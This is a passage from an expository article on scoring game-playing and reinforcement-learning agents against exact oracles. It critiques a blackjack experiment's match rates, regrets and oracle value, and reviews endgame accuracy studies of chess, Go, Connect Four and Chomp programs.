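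Near ties cause a similar problem, because a match rate counts a loss of 0.0001 the same as a loss of 100. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) therefore reports regret alongside action accuracy. It divides the mean regret by the standard deviation of the action values, which makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare.

With continuous actions, exact matching is almost meaningless. If the best steering angle is 3 degrees, an agent that steers 3.01 degrees counts as wrong. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that when values vary continuously with the action, some actions are arbitrarily close to optimal, so no gap separates the best action from the rest. One measure Ouerdane and colleagues define for such tasks is the average squared distance between the agent's action and the optimal one. Like exact matching, though,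 this distance doesn't measure lost reward, since an error of one degree loses more reward beside a cliff than on an open plain.

In games, an "optimal" move may be one that keeps the best achievable result or one that reaches it as fast as possible. Anderson and colleagues consider only the result, so a player with a forced win can take a slower route without blundering. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used also scores speed, so it marks slower wins and faster losses as wrong. In one self-play game, the solver marked eight of the first 32 moves as wrong, but three of those eight did not change the result under perfect play. The match rate for the 32 moves is 75% if speed counts and 84% if only the result does.

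"Fastest" can have several meanings. Many chess endgame tables count the moves to checkmate, but Tamplin and Haworth note that human players more often aim for the next change in material, such as a capture. The best move for one goal may not be the best for the other. Anderson and colleagues also mention a softer definition of error that depends on the opponent. If two moves both draw under perfect play, but one gives a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong, choosing the other could count as a mistake.

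When players have hidden information or move simultaneously, the optimal policy may have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal policy picks each option a third of the time. Every option does equally well against that policy, so an agent that always plays rock has zero regret and a 100% match rate, even though an opponent who notices the habit will beat it every time.

To test for such habits, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where optimal play is random. No model randomised as the optimal policy does. In these games, however, an ideal opponent could exploit this weakness to gain only about 0.02 chips per deal against the best model and 0.13 against the weakest group.

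A stochastic policy can also get two very different match rates. Suppose an agent has two actions in every state and chooses the right one with 51% probability. Scoring its most likely action gives a 100% match with the oracle. Scoring the probability it gives to optimal actions gives 51%, which better describes how it will behave. The score should describe the policy that people will use. For example, a chess program's neural network may choose different moves alone than with a search, and Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) scored the two separately in *On the Road to Perfection?*.

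### Scores that reflect no skill

A list of every combination of feature values may include states that can't occur, and these can distort the result in either direction. If the commuter's list contained five impossible states in which both programs were right, their match rates would rise from 60% to 80%. Researchers should remove unreachable states, but not states that the agent can reach but avoids.

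Some reachable states can also inflate the agent's score. In a lost position, every move keeps the result, so any choice can count as correct. If half of the test positions are lost and the agent is right in half of the others, counting the lost ones as matches raises its score from 50% to 75%. Anderson and colleagues excluded lost positions and any others in which a blunder was impossible. Kong and colleagues did not score lost Chomp positions.

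The list may also include states the agent has never visited, where its action depends on the initial settings or a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a tabular agent has visited 200 of 1,000 states and learned the right action in all of them. In the other 800, its action values are all still zero, so it takes whichever action comes first in the program. If that action is right in 40% of the unvisited states, the match rate is 52%. If another action came first and was right in only 10%, the match rate would be 28%, although the agent had learned the same things. Reporting match rates separately for visited and unvisited states prevents this confusion.

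The reference policy itself may be unreliable in states that its own play never reaches. In a game with hidden cards, the best action depends on what the opponent probably holds, which a player infers from the opponent's earlier moves. If those moves have zero probability under the reference policy, the player can't use it to make that inference. To address this, Kingston and colleagues mixed a small amount of random play into the reference, so that every state became possible. In two of their five games, the resulting policy was still uniformly random in the states they wanted to test, and they withheld the scores.

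An untrained policy also gets some answers right. If a state has n legal actions and m of them are optimal, a uniformly random choice is optimal with probability m/n, and the average of m/n over the list is the chance level. Kingston and colleagues tested whether language models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs about what their opponents were hiding. The chance level ranged from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. A score of 60% is therefore 55% of the way from chance to a perfect score in Liar's Dice, but only 20% of the way in Kuhn poker. One of the three models did no better than chance overall.

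An agent can score above chance while ignoring the state if one action is often right. Kingston and colleagues grouped their results by model, game and opponent. In 10 of the 38 groups where the reference policy varied its action, the model's action never changed with the state. This was partly because the settings made each model always give its most likely answer. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, it happened much less often. They recommend withholding the score when the action never varies. Comparing the agent with the best constant policy, which takes the same action wherever it is legal, would also reveal the problem.

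### A 99% match rate that loses everything

Suppose an agent must take 100 steps across a bridge to win a prize of 1. At each step it can walk in the right lane, walk in the left lane with a penalty of 0.0001, or jump off and end the episode with no prize. The optimal policy stays in the right lane and earns 1.

Agent P walks in the right lane for 99 steps and then jumps. It matches the oracle in 99% of states but loses the whole prize in every episode. Agent Q walks in the left lane on 60 of the 100 steps, so it matches the oracle in only 40% of states, but it loses 0.006.

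| Measure | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Action-match rate | 99% | 40% |
| Mean state regret | 0.01 | 0.00006 |
| Worst state regret | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Share of states with regret above 0.001 | 1% | 0% |
| Return gap | 1 | 0.006 |

The episode measures also favour agent P, whose first wrong move is its hundredth and whose longest correct run is 99 moves. Weighting the match rate by visits changes nothing, because both agents visit every state once per episode. Only the measures that account for the size of each mistake, or ignore small mistakes, rank agent Q higher.

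A milder version of this contrast occurs in real tests. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small language model trained to play a board game. It chose an optimal move 77% of the time and never forfeited, yet it lost 84 of its 154 games, all to stronger models.

Choosing the tolerance also requires care, because small losses add up. If each step in the left lane lowered the return by 0.01, an agent that used it for all 100 steps would lose the entire prize, even though its regret at each step would not exceed a tolerance of 0.01. In general, regrets within the tolerance can lower an episode's return by up to the tolerance times the number of decisions.

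### What to report

| Measure | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Return gap | Total loss under the test conditions | Mistakes in states the agent rarely or never visits |
| Action-match rate | How widely the agent has learned optimal actions | The size of each mistake |
| Mean state regret, uniform | Average loss across the list | How often each state occurs, and whether the loss comes from a few large mistakes or many small ones |
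| Worst state regret | The largest single mistake on the list | How many such mistakes there are, how often they occur, and anything missing from the list |
| Share above tolerance | How widespread costly mistakes are | Small losses that add up, and how far mistakes exceed the tolerance |
| First wrong move | How soon the agent leaves optimal play | The cost of the mistake and everything after it |
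| Longest correct run | Whether the agent can sustain optimal play | What happens outside the run |

No single measure is enough. At a minimum, a report that compares an agent with an oracle should give:

- the list of test states, the rule for excluding states, and the weights;
- the definition of "optimal", including how the oracle treats ties and slower wins;
- the match rate, next to the score of a random or untrained policy;
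- the return gap, and the mean regret with every state weighted equally;
- the worst regret and the state where it occurs, with the share of states above a tolerance chosen in advance;
- the share of listed states that the agent never visited in training, with separate scores for them.

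## The blackjack experiment

In March 2026, Song trained three learning methods on blackjack and compared each with an exact oracle, by average return and cell by cell. The results support the general point that averages can hide errors in rarely visited states, but the paper's worst regret and its value for optimal play both conflict with published blackjack tables.

### The rules and the infinite shoe

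A blackjack player bets against a dealer and tries to finish with the higher total without going over 21. Cards from 2 to 10 count at face value, picture cards count as 10, and an ace counts as 1 or 11. In the standard terms, given in *Exact Calculation of Expected Values for Splitting Pairs in Blackjack* (Nairn, 2019), a hand is *soft* if it has an ace that can count as 11 without taking the total over 21, and *hard* otherwise. An ace and an 8 make a soft 19, while an 8, a 7 and an ace make a hard 16.

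The player and the dealer each start with two cards, and one of the dealer's is face up. An ace with a ten-valued card is a *natural*. It pays the player 1.5 times the bet, unless the dealer has one too. A dealer who shows an ace or a ten checks the hidden card first, and a dealer's natural ends the hand at once. Otherwise the player has up to four options:

- *Stand*: take no more cards.
- *Hit*: take a card, then choose again.
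- *Double*: double the bet and take exactly one more card.
- *Split*: with two cards of equal value, add a second bet and play them as two hands.

A player who goes over 21 busts and loses immediately. After the player's turn, the dealer draws to 17 or more by fixed rules, and equal totals tie. In Song's version, the dealer stands on a soft 17, and the player can double on any first two cards, including after a split, and can split again up to four hands.

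Casinos deal from a *shoe* holding a limited number of decks, so each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Song used an infinite shoe, in which the next card always has a 4/13 chance of being worth ten and a 1/13 chance of having each other value. This makes an exact oracle much faster to compute. For a single deck, Nairn estimated that conventional methods would need 11,000 years of computer time to find exact values for splitting up to four hands, and a better algorithm cut that to 45 days. With an infinite shoe, Song's oracle takes under a tenth of a second.

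The list has 4,600 cells, an average of 460 for each of the dealer's ten possible cards. Each cell records the player's hand, the dealer's visible card and the stage of play, including how many times the player has split. In an infinite shoe, earlier splits affect only which actions are legal. The best play with a hard 12 against a 6 is therefore the same in the original hand as after two splits, but the list counts the two situations as separate cells.

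### The oracle equations

The oracle works backwards from finished hands. Solowiej (2008), in *Finding Blackjack's Optimal Strategy in Real-time and Player's Expected Win*, sets out the equations that such a calculation needs. Let p be the player's total, D the dealer's final total, and q(i) the probability that the next card has value i. All probabilities assume that the dealer has no natural, because the dealer has already checked. In units of the original bet, the action values are:

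Stand(p) = P(dealer busts) + P(D < p) − P(p < D ≤ 21)

Hit(p) = Σ q(i) × the larger of Stand(p + i) and Hit(p + i)

Double(p) = 2 × Σ q(i) × Stand(p + i)

Split = 2 × the value of one hand that starts with one of the two cards

Busting is worth −1 before any doubling. The D in the first equation covers only hands in which the dealer doesn't bust. The split formula works because the two new hands have the same expected value, even though their results aren't independent.

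*Infinite Blackjack*, a copy of tables from the gambling website Wizard of Odds, lists values for an infinite shoe. With 11 against a dealer's 6, hitting is worth 0.334 and doubling 0.667, exactly twice as much before rounding. The best play after hitting is to stand whatever card comes, so doubling's limit of one card doesn't matter. Against a ten, hitting is worth 0.119 and doubling 0.180, less than twice as much, because the player would sometimes want another card.

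Some choices are almost tied. With a hard 16 against a ten, standing is worth −0.5404 and hitting −0.5398, so standing has a regret of 0.0006. A learner would need about 15 million trials of each action to detect that difference at two standard errors. Although this is one of the more common decisions in blackjack, a two-card hard 16 other than a pair of 8s comes up against a ten only about 17,000 times in a million hands. Two other decisions are also close. Doubling instead of standing on a soft 18 against a 2 loses 0.002, and hitting instead of standing on a hard 12 against a 4 loses 0.0025.

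### Three learning methods

REINFORCE is an early policy gradient method. Song's version uses a tabular softmax policy, with a preference θ(s, a) for each legal action in each cell, and keeps a baseline b(s), an exponential average of past results in that cell. If the agent takes action a in cell s and the hand ends with result G, the standard update is

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + α × (G − b(s)) × (1 − π(a|s))

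where α is the step size. For each legal action c that the agent didn't take, the last factor is −π(c|s). Suppose four actions are equally likely, the baseline is 0, α is 0.1, and the agent doubles and wins 2. The preference for doubling rises by 0.15 and the other three fall by 0.05 each. A *mask* gives illegal actions a probability of zero.

The other two methods judge whole policies by their returns. *Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation* (SPSA) nudges every parameter up or down at random, measures the return, reverses all the nudges and measures again. It estimates the slope for each parameter from the same difference:

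estimated slope for parameter i = [J(θ + cΔ) − J(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

Here c is the size of the nudge and each Δᵢ is +1 or −1. Two measurements are enough to estimate the slopes for any number of parameters, but each estimate also includes the effects of all the other parameters. Suppose one parameter has a true slope of 0.2 and another, in a rare cell, has a slope of 0.00001. With small nudges and perfect measurements, the estimate for the second parameter is 0.20001 if the two nudges had the same sign and −0.19999 if they didn't. It would take about 400 million repetitions to average the noise down to the size of the rare cell's slope.

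The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) draws a batch of policies at random, tests them, and centres the next batch on the best few. If the tests never reached a cell, the best policies' settings for it are random draws. The method narrows its search as it goes, so it can settle on an arbitrary action in such a cell.

### Results and the two averages

| Method | Training budget | Return per hand | Return gap | Action-match rate |
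|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 million hands | −0.04688 | 0.045 | 46.37% |
| CEM | 7.5 million evaluations | −0.3303 | 0.329 | 39.46% |
| SPSA | 4.8 million evaluations | −0.4175 | 0.416 | 38.63% |
| Oracle | – | −0.00161 | 0 | 100% |

REINFORCE did best by both measures on the smallest budget. Its return gap is less than a seventh of CEM's, but its match rate is only seven percentage points higher. SPSA and CEM have similar match rates, but on hard totals SPSA's regret is spread across the chart, while CEM's is larger and falls in fewer cells.

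REINFORCE's mean regret over the cells is 0.257 bets, nearly six times its return gap of 0.045. The agent chose wrongly in about 2,467 of the 4,600 cells, so its regret in those cells averages 0.48 bets. Near ties therefore can't fully explain the low match rate.

The two averages differ because the return gap weights each cell by how often the agent visits it. In about 91% of hands, neither side has a natural, so the agent makes at least one decision. If its regret averaged 0.257 over the decisions it made, the return gap would be at least 0.23 per hand. The actual gap was 0.045, so the average regret of those decisions was at most 0.05. Most of the agent's large errors must be in cells it rarely visited.

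One rare cell is a pair of 8s against a dealer's 6 when the player has already split into four hands. The chance of starting with two 8s against a 6 is 1/169 × 1/13, or about 455 in a million hands. If the player always splits 8s, about 2.7% of those hands, or 12 in a million, grow to four hands. One of the hands still waiting for its second card must then receive another 8. By this rough calculation, the expected number of such pairs is 2.7 in a million hands, about one for every 6,000 occurrences of the two-card 16 against a ten.

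To reach this cell, a learner that still chooses at random among four actions must also split three times, which would happen only about once in 20 million hands. REINFORCE trained on one million hands.

Other cells that follow a split are more common, but they share only a small part of the data. In *Blackjack Deviations*, Shackleford simulated near-optimal play with six decks and found that the player split first in about 2.5% of the hands that reached a decision or paid the player for a natural. At that rate, all the cells after a split, at every depth, would share about 25,000 of a million hands.

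### A threshold passed too early

Song reports that REINFORCE had passed the paper's 95% and 99% convergence thresholds by hand 116,672, less than an eighth of the way through training. If the thresholds refer to the oracle's return, this is hard to reconcile with a final gap of 0.045. Even a learner that starts by losing a whole bet per hand must come within about 0.01 of the oracle to cover 99% of the distance.

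Noise could produce such a crossing. Shackleford's simulations give a variance of 1.295 per hand for a similar six-deck game, and allowing doubling after a split adds 0.038, which makes the standard deviation about 1.15 bets. Hannum and Cabot (2005) give a rougher figure of 1.1 in *Casino Math*. A player who splits one hand into four and doubles them all can win or lose as many as eight bets.

The table below shows how often the agent's average reward would reach the oracle's level by luck if its true gap to the oracle had already shrunk to 0.045.

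| Hands in the average | Standard error | Chance of reaching the oracle's level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.115 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.0115 | 0.004% |

The first 116,672 hands contain 116 separate averages of 1,000 hands, so at least one would almost certainly reach the oracle's level. The true gap was probably larger that early in training, but even with a gap of 0.1, the chance that at least one average reaches that level is about 29%. A moving average has more chances to reach it because its windows overlap. If the windows were 10,000 hands long, noise would be unlikely to explain an average that high.

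Judging a method by when its average first crosses a threshold rewards a lucky peak, much like reporting the best of many evaluation scores. Requiring the average to stay above the threshold would reduce the problem, as would freezing the policy and testing it separately. However, measuring the frozen policy's return to within 0.001 at two standard errors would take about 5.3 million hands, more than five times REINFORCE's training budget.

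### Is a loss of 0.047 acceptable?

An agent that loses 0.047 bets per hand plays blackjack badly, even though it looks close to optimal on a plot that starts far lower. *Infinite Blackjack* gives an optimal loss of about 0.0051 bets per hand for these rules, so the agent loses about nine times as much as an optimal player. At $10 a hand, the agent loses $47 per 100 hands instead of about $5.

According to *Blackjack*, an online analysis that uses the Wizard of Odds spreadsheet, a player who never doubles or splits but always hits and stands correctly loses 0.024 per hand in an infinite shoe. REINFORCE's agent lost nearly twice that, even though it had all four actions available.

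SPSA and CEM both did worse than a player who stands on every hand. That player loses an average of 0.16 per hand, based on the values for standing in *Infinite Blackjack*, weighted by how often each starting hand and dealer's card occur. After millions of evaluations, CEM's agent lost twice as much and SPSA's lost 2.6 times as much. REINFORCE's agent lost less than a third as much as the always-stand player, so it had clearly learned something useful.

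Even a ninefold difference in expected loss can be hard to detect in a short session. If REINFORCE's agent and an optimal player each played 1,000 hands, the agent would finish ahead of the optimal player about one time in five. Hannum and Cabot calculate 95% limits for a casino's winnings from an expert who loses an average of 0.005 bets per hand. Over 1,000 hands, the limits are a casino loss of 65 bets and a gain of 75, and the agent's expected loss of 47 falls between them. Over 10,000 hands, the agent's expected loss of 469 bets exceeds the upper limit of 270.

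### An impossible worst mistake

Song reports a largest regret of 2.96262 bets for REINFORCE and attributes it to a failure to double on 11. That can't be right, because by the published values, hitting an 11 instead of doubling never loses more than 0.334 bets. Standing, the worst alternative, loses at most 0.938 bets, when the dealer shows a 7.

The decimals suggest a different mistake, doubling on a hard 21. A player who doubles there must take another card, which always busts the hand, and loses 2. A player who stands on 21 can't lose, so standing is worth 1 minus the probability that the dealer also makes 21. Against a ten, with the dealer's natural already ruled out, standing is worth 0.962624. The regret is therefore 0.962624 + 2 = 2.962624, which matches Song's figure to all five decimals. SPSA's worst regret, 2.93918, comes from the same mistake against a nine, where standing is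 worth 0.939176.

The rules don't allow that mistake. A player can double only on the first two cards, and a hard 21 needs at least three because the highest hard total with two cards is 20. In the list of states in Wakin and Rozell's *A Markov Chain Analysis of Blackjack Strategy*, a player with more than two cards can only hit or stand, and no two-card hand has a hard total of 21.

There are two likely explanations. The list may contain an impossible cell, such as a two-card hard 21 or a longer hand on which the mask still permits doubling. Or the program may have treated an ace as fixed at 11. Nairn notes that an ace and a ten-valued card after a split count as an ordinary 21, not a natural. Doubling that hand is legal if the casino allows doubling on any two cards after a split. The ace can count as 1, so the hand can't bust on the next card. Doubling it against a ten is worth 0.180,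 with a regret of 0.783.

Song's paper doesn't make this comparison, and the correct explanation can't be determined from the published values. Either explanation would affect other results besides the maximum. If 40 of the 4,600 cells had this fault and the agent doubled in all of them, they would add about 0.025 to the mean regret, a tenth of the reported 0.257. Impossible cells would also distort the match rate.

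Very large mistakes are possible even without the faulty cells. For example, a player dealt two tens against an 8 can legally double. Standing is worth 0.792 and doubling −1.703, so the regret is 2.495. A corrected analysis might therefore find a worst regret almost as large, but it would have to be in a cell that a player can reach.

### The oracle's own value

Song gives the value of optimal play as −0.00161 per hand. The long-published figure in *Infinite Blackjack* is −0.00511734, a loss about three times as large. Solowiej independently calculated −0.005186 for an infinite deck with doubling after splits and resplitting of all pairs except aces. The last two figures differ slightly, probably because Solowiej's program lets each of the first two hands split only once more.

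More generous rules for aces would not close the gap. Allowing the player to resplit aces improves Solowiej's figure to −0.004509. Hannum and Cabot estimate that letting the player draw further cards to split aces adds another 0.0014. Together, the two rules bring the value to about −0.0031, a loss still nearly twice Song's.

Song's simulations of the oracle policy gave −0.0042 and −0.0048, both closer to the published value (−0.0051) than to the oracle's (−0.0016). The second figure comes from 100,000 hands, so its standard error is 1.15/√100,000 = 0.0036, and its 95% interval, from about −0.012 to +0.002, contains both values. If the other run was the same length, pooling the two gives −0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0026, which is still too large to tell the values apart. Separating them at two standard errors takes about 430,000 hands. *Blackjack Notebook (bjnb)* (Hoppe, 2022) provides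 a program that simulates about 100 million hands a second, enough to reduce the standard error to about 0.0001 in one second.

As a further check, Song simulated three rule changes, also with 100,000 hands each, and compared the effects with published estimates:

| Rule change | Effect in Song's simulation | Hannum and Cabot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer hits a soft 17 | −0.00216 | −0.0020 |
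| No doubling after a split | −0.00138 | −0.0014 |
| Player may surrender for half the bet | +0.00078 | +0.0006 |

The agreement is closer than independent runs would normally give. The difference between two independent runs of this length has a standard error of 0.005, so any one of these effects would fall within 0.0002 of the published figure only about 3% of the time. The runs may have used the same sequence of cards, which would cancel most of the noise. If so, the comparison is good evidence that the rule changes work as intended, but not that the value of the basic game is correct, because an error common to all the runs would also cancel.

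The source of the discrepancy is uncertain. The dealer's probabilities are probably correct, because the worst regrets match the published values for standing on 21 against a nine and a ten. One conjecture is that the calculation paid the player 1.5 bets when both the player and the dealer had a natural, instead of scoring a tie. This happens in (8/169)² = 0.22% of hands, so the mistake would raise the value by 0.0034, from −0.0051 to about −0.0018, which would account for nearly all of the discrepancy. It would matter little, since a hand with a natural involves no decision and the optimal action in every cell would stay the same. An error in the values of splits would be more serious because it could change which actions count as optimal.

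In either case, the return gap hardly changes. REINFORCE's gap is 0.042 measured from −0.0051 and 0.045 measured from −0.0016. With either value, its average return looks much better than its cell-by-cell record.

### Bet size as a negative control

Song also tested whether varying the bet could help. In an infinite shoe, past cards give no information about the next hand, so no betting pattern can turn a losing game into a winning one. If the average loss is 0.005 per unit bet, betting ten units loses 0.05 per hand on average. Betting the table minimum therefore minimises the expected loss, which Song confirmed with a proof and simulations. This result is a useful check on the experiment, because a method that appeared to profit from raising its bets would have been fitting noise.

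Larger bets also raise the chance of going broke within a fixed number of hands. Multiplying every bet by ten has the same effect as dividing the starting money by ten, and with the same cards, a player who starts with less goes broke whenever a richer one does. But whether a larger bet is worse depends on the objective. It was better for the gambler in the earlier example, who needed to reach four chips.

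### How far the results extend

The experiment covers one configuration, with a single main set of rules, so it can't show how much the 46% would change with longer training, different step sizes or more exploration. The result might also be very different in a simpler version of the game. In *Optimizing Blackjack Strategy with Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and Luxsuwong found that Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, had nearly converged on the standard strategy after a million iterations. They used OpenAI's infinite-deck environment, in which the player can only hit or stand.

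Song's agents also used a table with no sharing between cells. In an infinite shoe, this makes the agent relearn the same decision at each split depth, with less data each time. Merging cells with the same cards and legal actions would leave the optimal policy unchanged and would probably raise the match rate considerably. A neural network might get some of the same benefit by generalising. The 46% is therefore partly a result of how Song represented the game.

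The paper also lacks an untrained baseline. If each cell has one best action, random play would choose it 50% of the time in a cell with two legal actions and 25% of the time in a cell with four, and all three agents' match rates fall within that range. If random play scored 38% overall, an agent could match REINFORCE's 46.37% by knowing the best action in 13.5% of the cells and guessing in the rest, and SPSA would have learned almost nothing by this measure. Finn included a random player in *Model-free Q-learning of Blackjack* and found that Q-learning beat it with each of three representations of the game but never matched the known optimum.

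Song suggests that the same problem could affect robot control and drug dosing, but the experiment tests neither. Both usually involve continuous quantities and function approximation, and lack an exact oracle, so evidence about them has to come from other work.

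## Strong game programs compared with perfect play

Song's blackjack agent was a table trained on a million hands. The strongest game programs use neural networks, learn from millions of games and look ahead before each move, so they may make far fewer errors in rare states, or different kinds of errors. Researchers can check this in games, or parts of games, that have an exact solver.

In 2002, Romein and Bal solved awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, and used the solution to score two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari. Marvin chose a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%, although people had assumed that both were almost perfect, as Husna and Müller recount in *Analysing KATAGO* (2025).

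Many newer programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018 and which learns by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which consists of hundreds or thousands of simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it with the network. At every step, the simulation takes the move a with the largest

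Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n(a) is the number that tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high network probability or that the search has rarely tried. The program then plays the move with the most simulations.

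The search can correct the network, but this takes many simulations if the network gives the right move a very low probability. Suppose c = 1, an untried move counts as Q = 0, and the current favourite scores about 0.3. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of only 0.1 after 10,000 simulations. The search doesn't try it until the bonus reaches 0.3, after about 90,000 simulations.

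### Chess endgames

Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on endgames with three and four pieces. They used every legal position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted mirror images once. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slower win counted as correct. They compared an early network with a much stronger one, each with and without search. Pooling their six four-piece endgames, which have 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

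| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

These figures count every position equally, like the 46% match rate in blackjack, but they show far fewer errors. The strong network alone was right in 99.8% of positions, and with search it made one mistake in about 29,000. A well-trained program therefore has almost no hidden errors in these simple endgames.

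The few errors that remained were unevenly spread. With a queen against a rook, the strong network on its own was wrong in 0.25% of positions. Its error rate was 2% in drawn positions, which made up only 3.4% of the set, and 0.15% in won ones. This breakdown is approximate, since the separate rates imply about 3,400 mistakes and the reported total is 4,011. In many other endgames, though, the network handled drawn positions better than won ones.

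Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by *decision depth*. For a won position, this is the number of moves by either player until checkmate. For a drawn position, it is the longest time to checkmate after a losing move. The network's error rate was higher at depths with fewer positions, which suggests that it learned less about scarce positions. However, they counted positions in the endgame tables and left counting those in Leela's training games to future work. The scarce positions may also be harder to play.

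*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish, a chess engine that uses a smaller, faster network. Without search, Leela was wrong in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. Leela's error rates were higher than in the 2021 study, but the program version and the mix of endgames also differed. The results without search are a poor guide to how well Stockfish plays in practice, because its design relies on deep search. When both programs searched 400 positions per move in four of the endgame sets, the errors fell sharply and the difference between the programs narrowed.

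Their figures provide another test of whether rare positions cause errors. In the 13 sets with four or five pieces, draws were rarest in queen against rook (5% of positions) and queen and rook against pawn (3%). Leela's error rate in draws was 5.8 times its rate in wins in the first set and 3.0 times in the second, the two highest ratios of the 13. But in rook against rook, Leela made fewer errors in wins than in draws, even though wins were the minority, at 29% of positions.

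Some of Stockfish's errors were in common, apparently simple positions. With a queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in more than half of the won positions, and a human would usually capture it. Without search, Stockfish was about five times as likely to throw away the win in these positions as in those where the pawn was safe.

A small search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one position from the 2021 study, Leela's network ranked a winning pawn move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search returned to the pawn move for good after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the network and the early search both chose a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. Deeper search eventually corrected the errors in all the examples that Haque and colleagues examined.

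### Go endgames

Husna and Müller ran a similar test on KataGo, the Go program that adversaries had beaten by steering it into unusual positions. They used 22 puzzles from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book on Go endgames. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by half a point. They added versions that Müller had earlier modified so that an exact solver could handle them, positions from the solver's perfect games, and positions from simplified versions of one puzzle. Any winning move counted as correct.

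| Test set | Positions | Strong network alone | With 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The sets differ greatly in difficulty. The original puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while many positions in the last two sets have four to ten. The percentages for the puzzles are also imprecise, because each puzzle changes the result by 4.5 percentage points.

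*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that KataGo won 109 matches (90.8%) and lost 11 against the solver when it started from winning positions in the perfect games. The solver won all 120 games when it had the winning side. (KataGo used 500 simulations per move according to the paper, but 100 according to the slides.) A program can succeed on 98% of single positions and still lose one match in 11, because it has to make several correct decisions in a row. If each decision had an independent 98.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting six in a row right would be about 90%.

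More search did not reliably correct KataGo's errors. Husna and Müller doubled the number of simulations ten times, from 100 to 102,400. With the strong network, the success rate rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo estimated White's chances at below 40% after every move. By 25,600 simulations, it was using almost all of them on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one with further search. It rated the losing moves about as highly as the winning ones, so extra simulations did little to help it choose correctly.

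KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, and often made a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. That mistake can decide the game when the margin is half a point. In ordinary games, one player is often further ahead, so the same mistake would probably not change the result and would barely affect KataGo's win rate.

The definition of a mistake also affected the scores. In most of the positions from perfect games, one move improves the position more than any other. KataGo's network found a winning move in 93% of these positions but the strongest move in only 82%. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo mainly learns to find any win instead of learning small differences between moves.

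### Connect Four and Chomp

The chess and Go studies tested programs that other people had trained. Kong and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero agents to play Connect Four and Chomp, then tested them in games against themselves and in positions reached by random legal moves.

In Connect Four, the agents agreed with the solver on 78.5% of the moves in 60 of their own games, and every game contained at least one mistake. In the randomly reached positions, they agreed on 33 of 56 moves, or 58.9%. Since the solver also scores speed, both figures understate how often the agents preserved the result. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 46% to 71%, which is entirely below 78.5%.

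The agents' lower score outside their own games fits the idea that they play worse in unfamiliar states. But many of their errors came at the start of the game, with the first mistake on the first or second move on average. In the only full game by these agents that Kong and colleagues published, the opening move turned a forced win into a forced loss. Every game starts from the empty board, so rarity can't explain an error there.

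The results in Chomp were similar. All 60 games on the 9×10 board and all 60 on the 10×11 board began with a losing move. The larger board has only one winning first move out of 110. But in the published games on square boards, the agents took every win they had. Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror the opponent.

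Kong and colleagues trained these agents on only 14,000 self-play games for Connect Four and 7,000 for Chomp, with three training runs per setting, so the results don't show what a well-trained agent would do. They also tested a version with an extra training term that rewards the network for giving high probabilities to the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, all 793 moves this version made in its own 60 games were correct. In positions reached by random moves, it chose correctly in 29 of 35 (83%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 92%).

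All 793 correct moves were the first player's. The first player always left the second without a winning move, so the games never tested what the agent would do as second player with a chance to win. Perfect play in its own games therefore covered only a narrow part of the task. In the 9×10 results, by contrast, the same method was right in all 34 sampled positions but played only 34 of its 60 games perfectly. These samples are too small to establish a general rule about where such agents fail.

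Kong and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from the training signal. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the final result of each self-play game. In the Connect Four games, players won from 117 of the 814 positions that were lost under perfect play, because their opponents failed to take advantage. Training on such games would label 14% of those lost positions as wins.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compared AlphaZero with a method that looks one move ahead from each position and uses the best of the network's current estimates as the training target, instead of the final result. Both methods used the same basic network and the same number of training examples. The paper tested them on 3,000 Connect Four positions and 445 positions from Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite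 sides of a board.

The simpler method learned more accurate position values than AlphaZero and chose moves competitively while looking only one move ahead. This is consistent with final results being a poor training signal, but the methods also explored differently. An agent can also have accurate values and choose bad moves, or the reverse. Boige and colleagues point out that adding the same error to every value would make the estimates less accurate without changing any decision. They therefore also measured regret, and played each agent against the solver to see how often it did worse than the true value of the opening.

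### Champions and experts in Nim

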